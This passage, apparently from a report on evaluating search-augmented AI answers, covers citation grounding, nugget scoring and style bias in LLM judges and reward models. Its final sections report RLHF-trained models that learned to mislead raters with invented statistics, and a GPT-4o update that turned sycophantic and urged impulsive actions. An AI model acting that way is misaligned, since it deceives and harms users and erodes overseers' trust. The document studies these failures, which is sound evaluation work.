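| Oumi | SimpleQA | Passages that Google's links point to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health conversations | Pages cited for the statement | 56.7% |

Differences in method probably explain much of this spread. Oumi looked only at the passages that Google's links highlight, so a claim supported only elsewhere on the same page counted as unsupported. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, so a claim could count as supported even if its own link was wrong.

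The same answers can look mostly grounded or mostly ungrounded, depending on which pages count as support. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also put questions to their models directly. The citation right after a claim supported it in only 30 to 46% of cases. Many of the other claims were supported by another page cited in the same answer or by a search result that the answer didn't cite. Counting all of these pages reduced the share of unsupported claims to roughly 15 to 20%, though it was somewhat higher on some platforms.

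Support rates also depend on the unit of text, such as a fact or a sentence. If each fact in an answer has an 89% chance of being supported, and the facts are independent, a sentence that combines three of them has only about a 70% chance of being fully supported (0.89³).

About half of the searches by Xu and colleagues also concerned sports, while many of the health questions used by Agnoli and colleagues were long descriptions of a patient's situation. But topic alone can't explain the gap, because health overviews had the highest share of supported claims in Xu and colleagues' data, at 94.8%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions and stricter judge lowered the rate.

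Comparisons over time are only meaningful if the method stays the same. Oumi ran its test twice, before and after Google switched AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder reports that accuracy improved, but that the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. The rise may mean that the newer model relies more on memory. A change in how Google picks the passages to highlight could produce the same result, since Oumi checked only the highlighted passages.

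### How accurate the answers are

On SimpleQA, about 91% of the Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi could assess gave the correct answer, and 39% were both correct and fully supported. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. This addresses the errors but not whether the questions resemble real searches. The 91% also reflects only whether the requested fact was correct, so an overview that gives the right date may still be wrong about something else.

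Health questions need a more detailed answer key. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations from OpenAI. For each conversation, doctors listed what a good response should include and avoid, with points for each item. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against 41,180 of these items. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

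Missing content, such as a caveat that doctors expected, accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy figure doesn't mean that nearly half of the claims were false. Outright errors were still common. The doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of these overviews contained one.

A broad check for factually incorrect information missed many of the specific errors that doctors had named. When the list included this check, 93.4% of overviews passed it. Among those that passed and for which doctors had also named a specific error, 28% made that error. An evaluator who can predict the likely mistakes should list them, because a judge told to look for anything wrong will overlook some.

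Grounding and accuracy were almost unrelated in this audit, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from memory or add citations afterwards, or that the pages themselves may be out of date.

These measurements would also have missed a moderate relationship. Each overview had only about 3.5 checkable statements, so its grounding score is coarse, and the classifier that checked the statements disagreed with people on 19 of 100. Grounding scores also don't measure missing content, which accounts for most of the lost points. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* compared individual claims instead of whole answers and did find a link. ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 for factuality when the attached citation supported them and 2.84 when no page did.

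The models that follow their sources most closely don't always choose the most suitable ones. Of the ten models that Seo and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku distorted its sources least often (in 12.3% of citations), but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable kinds of source. GPT-5 distorted its sources in 42.3% of citations, but only 8.0% of its citations were to unsuitable kinds of source. Ranking these two models by grounding therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by choice of source.

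### Grounding and perceived usefulness

Liu, Zhang and Liang also asked whether people find well-grounded answers more useful. Before seeing any citations, annotators rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each answer was helpful and informative.

| System (2023) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
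| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

They report that usefulness has a correlation of −0.53 with recall and −0.96 with precision, and conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have more unsupported statements or inaccurate citations. The correlations don't justify that conclusion. Correlating just the four rows of the table gives the same two figures, so they describe differences between four systems, not between thousands of answers. Without YouChat, the correlation for recall changes from −0.53 to +0.96. The correlation for precision stays negative, but three or four systems are too few to establish a general pattern.

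The paper's explanation is more convincing than the correlations. Bing Chat stuck closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat accurately cited two pages about biological evolution, while YouChat discussed society without citing anything.

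A small study of mathematics tutoring found a similar problem. In *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model answer middle-school students' questions about algebra and geometry, using prompts that varied how closely it followed a textbook. People preferred answers that drew on the textbook, but not when they stuck to it too closely. A textbook explains a topic to a whole class, so repeating it may not help a student who is confused about one step. In both studies, people seem to dislike text that was written for a different question, and neither study suggests that they dislike having evidence for a claim.

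### Nugget scores and votes

Citation recall and precision don't penalise omissions. A **nugget** is a piece of information that a good answer should contain, and a nugget score is the share of nuggets that the answer covers. For the Pluto question, the nuggets would include the date of the vote and the orbit-clearing condition. An answer with only the date could have perfect citation recall but would cover only one of those two nuggets.

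*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nugget scores predict votes. The University of Waterloo team took 5,103 *Search Arena* comparisons in which the user had asked a single question. They downloaded the pages the systems had used and selected the 50 most relevant passages for each question. GPT-4.1 read these passages and both answers, wrote a list of about 12 nuggets, and marked each nugget as present, partly present or absent in each answer. A comparison counted as a tie if the two scores differed by no more than 0.07, so a lead of one nugget was usually enough to win.

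The nugget score agreed with voters in 54.7% of cases when they preferred the first answer and in 52.5% when they preferred the second. Because the score could also result in a tie, random guessing among all three outcomes would agree less than half the time. The next table combines all 3,475 comparisons in which the voter picked a winner and adds the results for GPT-4.1 as an ordinary LLM judge of the same pairs.

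| Verdict | Nugget score | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the voter | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| Opposite winner | 23.5% | 31.7% |
| Tie | 22.9% | 2.2% |

A method that called as many ties as the nugget score but otherwise guessed would have matched the votes about 39% of the time. The judge's verdicts matched the votes more often than the nugget score did, but they also contradicted the votes more often, because the judge almost never called a tie. When each method picked a winner, the nugget score matched the vote 69.5% of the time and the judge 67.6%. The experts who reviewed a sample of *Search Arena* votes agreed with users about as often (68%). With nuggets, a developer can also see which facts the losing answer lacked.

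The result shows that people tend to prefer answers that cover more, but not that they prefer true ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the nuggets partly from the answers, so a false claim could become a nugget and earn points for the answer that made it. If one answer says that Pluto fell below a minimum size, that claim may end up on the list, and the correct answer then loses points for omitting it. Longer answers also supply more nuggets, so part of the agreement may reflect the preference for length.

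The team's test supports this reading. When GPT-4.1 saw only the two answers and none of the web pages, agreement with voters was almost the same, at 54.8% and 52.4%. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues see this as a strength, because the method still works when pages are unavailable. But it also means that the web pages, which could have brought in outside evidence, made little difference to how well the scores predicted votes.

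They also looked at reversals, where the voter preferred one answer but the other had the higher nugget score. By question type, the share of comparisons that were reversals ranged from 9% for requests classed as harmful to 19% for ambiguous questions. By language, it ranged from 13% for French to 20% for German. One user had typed only "Potatoes", and no list of nuggets could have settled what the user meant. An answer about history and nutrition had the higher nugget score, but the user preferred one about varieties and cooking.

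Ambiguity explains only a few of the reversals. The 196 ambiguous questions account for about 37 of the 817, and even questions that needed a lot of knowledge had a reversal rate of 15%. Most reversals must have other causes, such as layout, tone, careless votes or errors in the nuggets.

To measure accuracy as well as coverage, an evaluator should write the nuggets from independent sources before seeing any answers, and subtract points for specific false claims. HealthBench does both, and about 30% of the items that Agnoli and colleagues used describe content to avoid. Experts need time to write such lists, but evaluators can reuse them for every new system until the facts change.

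### Where the checks go wrong

Evaluators can't retrieve many of the cited pages. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the 396,670 addresses their models cited, and most failures were on forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated access. Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from social media and video sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate of unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues reported would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. An evaluator should report unreachable pages as a separate category and show how the result changes if all of them support the claims that cite them or none do.

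A correct claim can also appear unsupported because the page has since changed. In the same audit, only 48% of claims about climate had support, because many of the searches were for the day's weather. Google may have reported the temperature correctly, but the forecast had changed by the time the researchers saved the page.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with web search invented 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited. The study looks up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish invented addresses from pages that have since disappeared. It also describes a test of scientific citations in which models verified claims almost perfectly when they could read the cited paper, but only 66 to 80% of the time when it was behind a paywall.

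When claims are vague or only partly supported, the result depends on what the evaluator counts as support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three models gave for biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and didn't support it in 15.9%. A yes-or-no label would therefore give a success rate of either 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counted. A second judge put the share of unsupportive papers at 10.6% instead of 15.9%, so even the clearest failures depended partly on the judge.

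Extracting the claims is another source of error. Two people checked 100 of the overviews in the audit by Xu and colleagues and found that Grok had invented no claims but had missed about one fact in six, so those facts were not checked against the sources.

Newer and larger judges still need human checks. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on deliberately difficult citations, of which only 18.4% supported their claim. It scored each judge by F1, which is high only if the judge finds most of the good citations and rarely passes a bad one. The scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 out of 1, and the differences between models were within the margin of error. The judges would probably do better on ordinary citations, most of which are easier.

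If people label a sample, the evaluator can correct for the judge's errors. In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier called HallOumi, which found support for 47.1% of the cited statements. They then labelled 100 statements by hand. People found support for 67 of these, and HallOumi had passed 51 of the 67, or 76% (its sensitivity). It had rejected 30 of the other 33, or 91% (its specificity). The corrected share is

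(observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 56.7%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 statements labelled by hand, not from the 12,175 that HallOumi judged. Labelling 400 statements by hand would roughly halve the interval's width, but running HallOumi on more overviews would hardly narrow it.

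When people check a model's verdicts, the label with the most claims should also get a larger share of the checks. Xu and colleagues had people review 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and 98 were right. This tested the failure labels well, but "clear support" covers 85% of all claims and got only 20 checks, one of which found an error. If 5% of the "clear support" verdicts were wrong, that would affect about 4,100 claims, more than the audit found to be contradicted by their sources. If those claims had no support, the total share of unsupported claims would be about 15% instead of 11%.

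Finally, the evaluator has to test the product that people use. Developers can reach many of the same models through a programming interface (API), which is easier to automate but may behave differently. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only half of the requests sent through the API. It cited 31 sites in total, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. The API versions of Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar were much closer to the public products, but an evaluator has to test both versions to find that out.

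## Scoring style separately from content

Once an evaluator knows which style people prefer, they can measure how closely a system's answers match it. This style score should stay the same if a fact in the answer becomes false, and adding a heading shouldn't change the grounding score. People and LLM judges both struggle to separate style from content, so the evaluator has to design the test to keep them separate.

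### Features a program can count

The easiest way to score style is to count features of each answer. A short program can count the words, headings, bullets and links, and it gives the same result each time. Two other measures require the list of claims from the accuracy check. One is the number of words before the sentence that answers the question, which would be several hundred for the 900-word answer about Pluto. The other is the number of citations per claim, which would be 1.25 for the eight-sentence answer with ten citations.

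To turn a count into a score, the evaluator compares it with what people want. If people prefer 40 to 80 words when they look up a fact, the score is the share of answers to factual lookups that fall within that range. An average would hide how much the answers vary. A system that writes half its answers in 20 words and the other half in 400 averages 210 words, although none of them is close to that length. The range should also depend on the type of question, since *Search Arena* found that length mattered less than half as much for factual lookups as for all prompts.

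Counting headings and words is enough to reveal large differences in style. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on sets of replies to the same user messages, written under different instructions. After training on replies from a model that had no information about the user, Llama put headings in 71.5% of its answers and wrote a median of 497 words. After training on replies from a model that was given a description of the user, it put headings in 12.9% and wrote a median of 195 words. These counts don't measure whether the headings helped anyone, so someone has to read the answers to judge that.

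### Written criteria

A style criterion works best when two readers would apply it in the same way. For example, "The first sentence answers the question" is better than "The answer is well organised", and "Each link is next to the claim it supports" is better than "The citations look professional". Confidence shouldn't be a style criterion, because more confident wording can change what the answer claims.

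A judge asked to score style and correctness separately may not score them independently. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four judge models, all now old, for an overall verdict and for separate ones on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the systems they compared, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, against 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. They conclude that judges implicitly give style a very large weight, but each judge may instead have picked a favourite and then rated its style to match, as people often do. Under either explanation, the style score provided almost no information beyond the overall score. An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking about one criterion per prompt and leaving out the overall verdict.

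### Fit to a particular user

Users' stated wishes can serve as the criteria, and when users don't state any, a model can try to infer the criteria from their earlier choices. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model that reads some of a user's past choices, describes the user, writes weighted criteria for the question at hand and scores each answer against them. The paper tested how often such models predict which of two answers a user chose, using data from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, the study that preceded *PRISM-X*.

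| Scoring method (all use Llama 3.1 8B) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Reward model trained on everyone's choices | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, combining 24 scorings | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the plain judge is nearly useless here. Most of the improvement comes from learning what people in general choose, which fits the finding in *PRISM-X* that shared taste matters more than individual taste. The last row combines 16 scorings for the user with eight based on similar users. But all these choices were between whole answers, so a model that predicts them well measures both content and style.

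Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models score a different answer highest when the user wants a different style. They defined five style dimensions (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence) with five levels each. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in clearly different styles, and then four versions of the request, each suited to one of the answers. In the task of defining armed robbery, for example, a request for a precise legal definition suited a terse, highly formal answer, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop suited a casual, wordy one.

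The best of 24 reward models picked the intended answer from two in 69.97% of cases. With four answers, where guessing would give 25%, the best result was 49.27%, from Qwen3-235B instructed to rank all four. When Zhou and Li reworded a request twice without changing the preference, Qwen gave the same full ranking all three times in only 16.34% of cases. Skywork-Reward-V2, a much smaller model trained to score each answer, was almost as accurate (49.16%) and kept its ranking in 57.95% of cases, so it is the better choice for a style score that has to be repeatable.

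The test may not fully separate style from content, because seven different models wrote the answers and two answers to one task can differ in both. Zhou and Li verified the correctness of the mathematics and code and inspected a fifth of all the tasks by hand, but they didn't collect choices from users, so it's unknown how often people would pick the intended answer.

A style that suits someone at first can become tiresome later. Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LikeBench*, had five models talk with simulated users over ten sessions of five turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 50 users with detailed personalities, and scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven criteria:

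- matching the user's emotional state
- matching their formality
- explaining at the right level
- understanding references
- choosing a comfortable length
- suiting their humour
- recalling personal details naturally

A criterion that didn't apply to a turn got no score, so a reply about a tax form lost nothing for containing no jokes.

GPT-5 had the highest average (3.94), just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (3.83). It did best at explaining at the right level (4.40) but scored only 3.49 for length, against 3.95 for Claude, because it often wrote long, thorough replies to users who wanted short ones. A single likability score would not have shown this. Models with better memory weren't always more likable. Qwen3 recalled more facts about its users, and more accurately, than DeepSeek R1, but R1's likability score was 28% higher.

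All five models' scores fell between the third and sixth sessions. Rahman and colleagues had made the later sessions harder, with more noise and more references to earlier conversations, so the fall doesn't show that users tire of a style. The human validation is also limited, because the team reviewed the outputs for five of the 50 users and reports no agreement rate. None of the seven criteria measures accuracy, so an appealing but false answer could score 5 on all of them.

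### Restyling an answer without changing its claims

All these scores apply to whole answers. To isolate style, an evaluator needs pairs of answers with the same content but different styles, and the hard part is making sure the content matches. The following procedure combines steps from several studies.

1. **List the claims with their qualifications.** "Usually", "in adults" and "as of 2024" belong on the list.
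2. **Protect exact material.** Doan and colleagues replace quotations, code, web addresses and numbers with placeholders before rewriting, restore them afterwards, and try again if one has gone missing.
3. **Rewrite both versions.** A model that adds bullets may also smooth the grammar, and people may be responding to that. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a method called RATE to deal with this. A model first rewrites the answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to take the feature out again. The comparison is between these two rewrites, so both carry the model's incidental changes.
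4. **Audit in both directions.** Check that every claim in the original survives, and that every claim in the new version was in the original. Label each pair as the same, with added content, with dropped content or with a changed scope.
5. **Compare the pairs that pass.** Use people if possible.

The audit has to be strict. When Doan and colleagues restyled users' messages to chatbots, a lenient LLM judge rated 96.6% of the conversations as preserving the user's intent. Under the stricter four-label check in step 4, only about three in four messages still made exactly the same request. Whether a rewrite preserves the request also depends on the rewriting model. In a separate test, Ministral adopted the requested style in about 96% of rewrites but preserved the request in only about 38%, while Gemma preserved it in about 77%.

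A single lost phrase can be enough to change the content, as with the 800 km figure from the draft definition of a planet.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | In most cases, gravity pulls a body more than 800 km wide into a ball. |
| Restyled | **Over 800 km wide:** gravity pulls the body into a ball. |
| Repaired | **Over 800 km wide:** gravity usually pulls the body into a ball. |

The restyled version is crisper, but it turns a tendency into a rule. A single lumpy body 900 km wide would make it false, while the original would still be true. It also reads like a size cut-off, the mistake behind the false claim about Pluto's size. A check of protected material would still pass it because the number is unchanged. If readers preferred this version, we couldn't tell whether they liked the layout or the firmer claim.

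Repairing failed pairs is better than dropping them. Qualified claims are the easiest to damage, so dropping failures would leave mostly simple questions. The evaluator should also report how often each style fails, because a style that repeatedly loses qualifications is risky to adopt, even if readers like it.

*PersonaFactory* also includes a pilot on restyling the replies themselves. Doan and colleagues wrote 12 response styles, such as compact expert prose without a preamble, or a gentle tone for stressful topics. Each style specifies register, structure, density, warmth, explanation, jargon, certainty and emoji. In every style, the reply must keep all the facts, steps, numbers and requested details that the answer needs, and must not invent facts, sources or statistics to fit the style.

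Certainty does not belong among the eight. Asking the model for a more certain style can lead it to drop qualifications such as "in most cases". The first rule may not prevent this, because a qualification is easy to overlook in a list of facts, steps and numbers. An evaluator who borrows the scheme should leave certainty out or keep it at the level the evidence supports.

In 604 conversations, MiniMax-M2.5 chose a style to suit each simulated user. The same model, acting as judge, then preferred replies in the matched style to replies in a random one by 60.0 to 39.9. This is weak evidence that matching works, because the model may have favored the styles it had chosen. Matched-style replies also only tied (49.7 to 50.1) with replies that used the user's description but had no assigned style. The preference for matched over random styles may therefore reflect random styles making replies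 worse, rather than matched styles making them better.

The more useful result for evaluators concerns whether the model writes a new reply in the style or restyles an existing one. A reply written without an assigned style served as the reference for content.

| Reply | Recognisably in the matched style | Same content as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| New, no assigned style | 35.1% | 44.6% |
| New, written in the matched style | 75.7% | 37.6% |
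| Existing reply, restyled | 67.1% | 96.9% |

Writing new replies in the style made it more recognisable, but most of them differed in content from the reference. Much of that difference has nothing to do with style, since even new replies without an assigned style matched the reference less than half the time. This may be acceptable to a developer who wants a distinctive voice, but an evaluator who wants content-matched pairs should restyle existing replies and audit the remaining 3%.

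In a second test, on existing datasets, the restyling step kept the original reply on 35% of turns because the restyled version had lost a protected passage. The median reply length rose from 344 words to 417, so an evaluator would have to control for length before attributing a win to style.

### Judges that reward the better-dressed answer

An LLM judge or reward model can compare answers reliably only if it doesn't mistake style for quality. The clearest test pairs a well-styled wrong answer with a plain right one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on nearly 40 reward models, which are now of historical interest. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists), and every right version was compared with every wrong one.

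The model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 74.7% when the styles were equal, and 46.6%, which is below chance, when the wrong answer had the richer style. A few models tended to favor the plainer style. SOLAR-10.7B did better when the right answer was the plainer one (69.4%) than when it was the richer one (57.5%), so an evaluator can't assume the direction of a model's style bias.

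In one example, a factual error changed a reward model's score less than a vague added clause did. The model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong sentence raised the score to 4.66. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, the longer wrong answer is preferred to the correct one with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.18), or about 54%.

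Feuer and colleagues found a similar imbalance in an LLM judge of the same period. Changing one important fact in every answer from a high-scoring model lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The model that compressed the answers had instructions to keep every claim but may well have lost some, which would justify part of that penalty. A change of tone doesn't justify a penalty seven times as large as the one for a serious error.

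Reward models learn such preferences from the human choices they are trained to predict. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data of four reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, people had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A model can therefore predict many choices by rewarding lists, whatever the lists contain.

They then tested these reward models and three LLM judges on pairs that differed in length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. The LLM judges preferred the more flattering answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people were about evenly split. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. Vagueness also affects content, however, because replacing a few specific claims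 with many general ones changes what the reader learns.

Formatting affects newer judges much less, but citations still influence them. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues tested three models on 500 pairs of answers for each kind of embellishment. The table shows how often the models chose the right answer.

| What the wrong answer had | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
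|---|---|---|---|
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Invented citations and credentials | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| The same, after a warning to the judge | 90.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% |

The formatting test used school mathematics problems, which a strong model can solve without help, so the first row may be too optimistic for questions that need a search. The wording and citation tests both used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Claude got 99% right when the wrong answers merely sounded confident, so it had probably learned most of the facts, yet the invented sources still misled it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as LLMs.

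Yin and colleagues also had each judge review its own verdict for bias. On invented citations, this helped less than the warning, raising Claude's accuracy only to 84.4%. In their reviews, judges typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still rated the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

The warning is easy to add and worth trying, but the test overstates its benefit because the invented citations always belonged to the wrong answer. A judge that distrusted all citations would also have improved. Good search-augmented answers have citations too, so an evaluator should add pairs in which the right answer has real sources and the wrong one has none, and should give the judge the text of the cited pages.

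### Checks before trusting a judge

An evaluation should show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. On pairs of different answers, Yin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict 12.6% of the time after a swap and gpt-oss-120b 20.0%. Even if these changes favour the first and second answers equally often, making the average bias zero, the individual verdicts are unreliable. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls position bias negligible because five judges favoured the first or second of two identical answers by at most 4 percentage points, but identical answers are easy to call a tie.

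The pairs used to test human raters, in which one answer has an altered fact, can also test a judge. The evaluator produces each answer in a plain and a rich style. The judge first compares the two plain versions, which shows whether it can detect the error at all. It then compares the wrong answer in the rich style with the correct answer in the plain style. The drop in accuracy between the two tests is the effect of style. For search-augmented answers, some of the errors should be in the citations, because the judges that Hou and colleagues tested hardly reacted when each title linked to a different paper.

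A judge of style needs the opposite test, in which it sees correct and incorrect versions of an answer written in the same style and rates only the style. If it consistently rates the incorrect version lower, its style score includes accuracy, and adding that score to the accuracy score counts the same error twice.

Padding answers tests whether a judge favours length. Soumik had answers expanded to about 2.8 times their length in a way that should have left the judge indifferent. Llama 3.3 favoured the longer version by 44 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter version by 12. Soumik also cut some answers off partway, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Both tests are necessary because a judge that always picked the shorter answer would never reward padding but would fail the truncation test. Tests of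 other features should keep length equal, as *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does when it selects its pairs.

A judge of style should prefer what people prefer, which isn't always a tie, so its choices should be compared with human votes on the same pairs. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured answers with lists 89.5% of the time. That figure alone overstates their bias, because people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs.

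Testing whether judges favour markdown more than people do requires a large enough human sample. In Soumik's test, four of five judges chose markdown over plain prose with the same content in 73 to 97% of 30 pairs, while two annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Soumik concludes that the judges are biased and that markdown has no real advantage in readability. But with only 60 human judgements, the margin of error is about 13 points even if all are independent. In the study by Leviathan and colleagues, raters preferred markdown in 84% of judgements, and compared with them, most of Soumik's judges would look normal. The two studies used different answers, and markdown probably suits some answers better than others, so an evaluator needs human votes on the kind of answers the product gives.

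## What training on style preferences does to truthfulness

Developers train models on the same kinds of votes and ratings that evaluators use to compare them, so models can learn the biases in that feedback. If raters like the style of a false answer and miss the error, training teaches the model to write more answers like it. Learning a style may also in itself make a model less accurate, even if no rater ever approved a false claim. Better ratings would help with the errors that raters reward, but not with those caused by learning the style.

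### How raters' mistakes reach the model

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so it has no reason to penalise an error that none of them noticed.

Suppose a polished false answer competes with a plain true one, as with the claim about Pluto's minimum size. Raters who miss the error choose the false answer 65% of the time. Those who catch it still choose it 20% of the time, perhaps because they think the error is minor. If a share c of raters catch the error, the false answer wins with probability

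W = 0.20c + 0.65(1 − c) = 0.65 − 0.45c

The false answer is therefore preferred overall unless at least a third of raters catch the error (0.15 / 0.45). In some of the reader experiments, only about a quarter of participants rejected a wrong answer.

| Raters who catch the error | Votes for the false answer | Its lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 10% | 60.5% | +0.43 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
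| 60% | 38% | −0.49 |

The last column is the difference between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores, which is what a reward model would learn from these votes.

Training can turn a small majority preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty and one answer's reward exceeds another's by some lead, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by e^(lead/β). When 10% of raters catch the error and β is 0.1, a common choice, the odds of the false answer rise about 70-fold. A model that used to write the false answer once for every 20 times it wrote the true one would now write it 78% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, so the calculation predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

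A reward model can also learn to favour polished answers from pairs in which neither answer contains an error. Suppose the polished answer gets 65% of the votes in 90 such pairs. In ten more pairs the polished answer is false, half the raters catch the error, and the false answer gets only 42.5% of the votes. A reward model that can detect polish but not errors will learn the average over all 100 pairs, about 63%. It will then score the false answers above the true ones, although the true ones got most of the votes.

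### Raters misled by trained models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a small DeepSeek model to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the DeepSeek model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because people who check programs mostly try simple cases.

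They then asked people whether the models' outputs were correct. For the questions, 35 raters had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved the output | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
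| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model was barely more accurate, but it was better at defending wrong answers. When asked what would follow from redirecting money to open-access journals, it chose the wrong option and supported it with invented statistics, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. Before training, the model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Its arguments also sometimes changed position halfway through, which exposed the error.

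These raters had to judge correctness, so their mistakes can't be explained as just a preference for a certain style. But the models are old and small, and the raters had little chance of checking the answers, because they had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take most people about 15 minutes.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So training with a reward doesn't have to make a model misleading.

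### When the goal is approval

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

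Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were a poor check on the training, because the training also depended on what users liked. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, describes a similar loop, in which preference training and single-score evaluation both reward warmth instead of substance.

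OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems such as hallucination or deception, even if users like the model. Its account is good evidence that approval can rise while behaviour gets worse, but weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up reward, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for factual accuracy.

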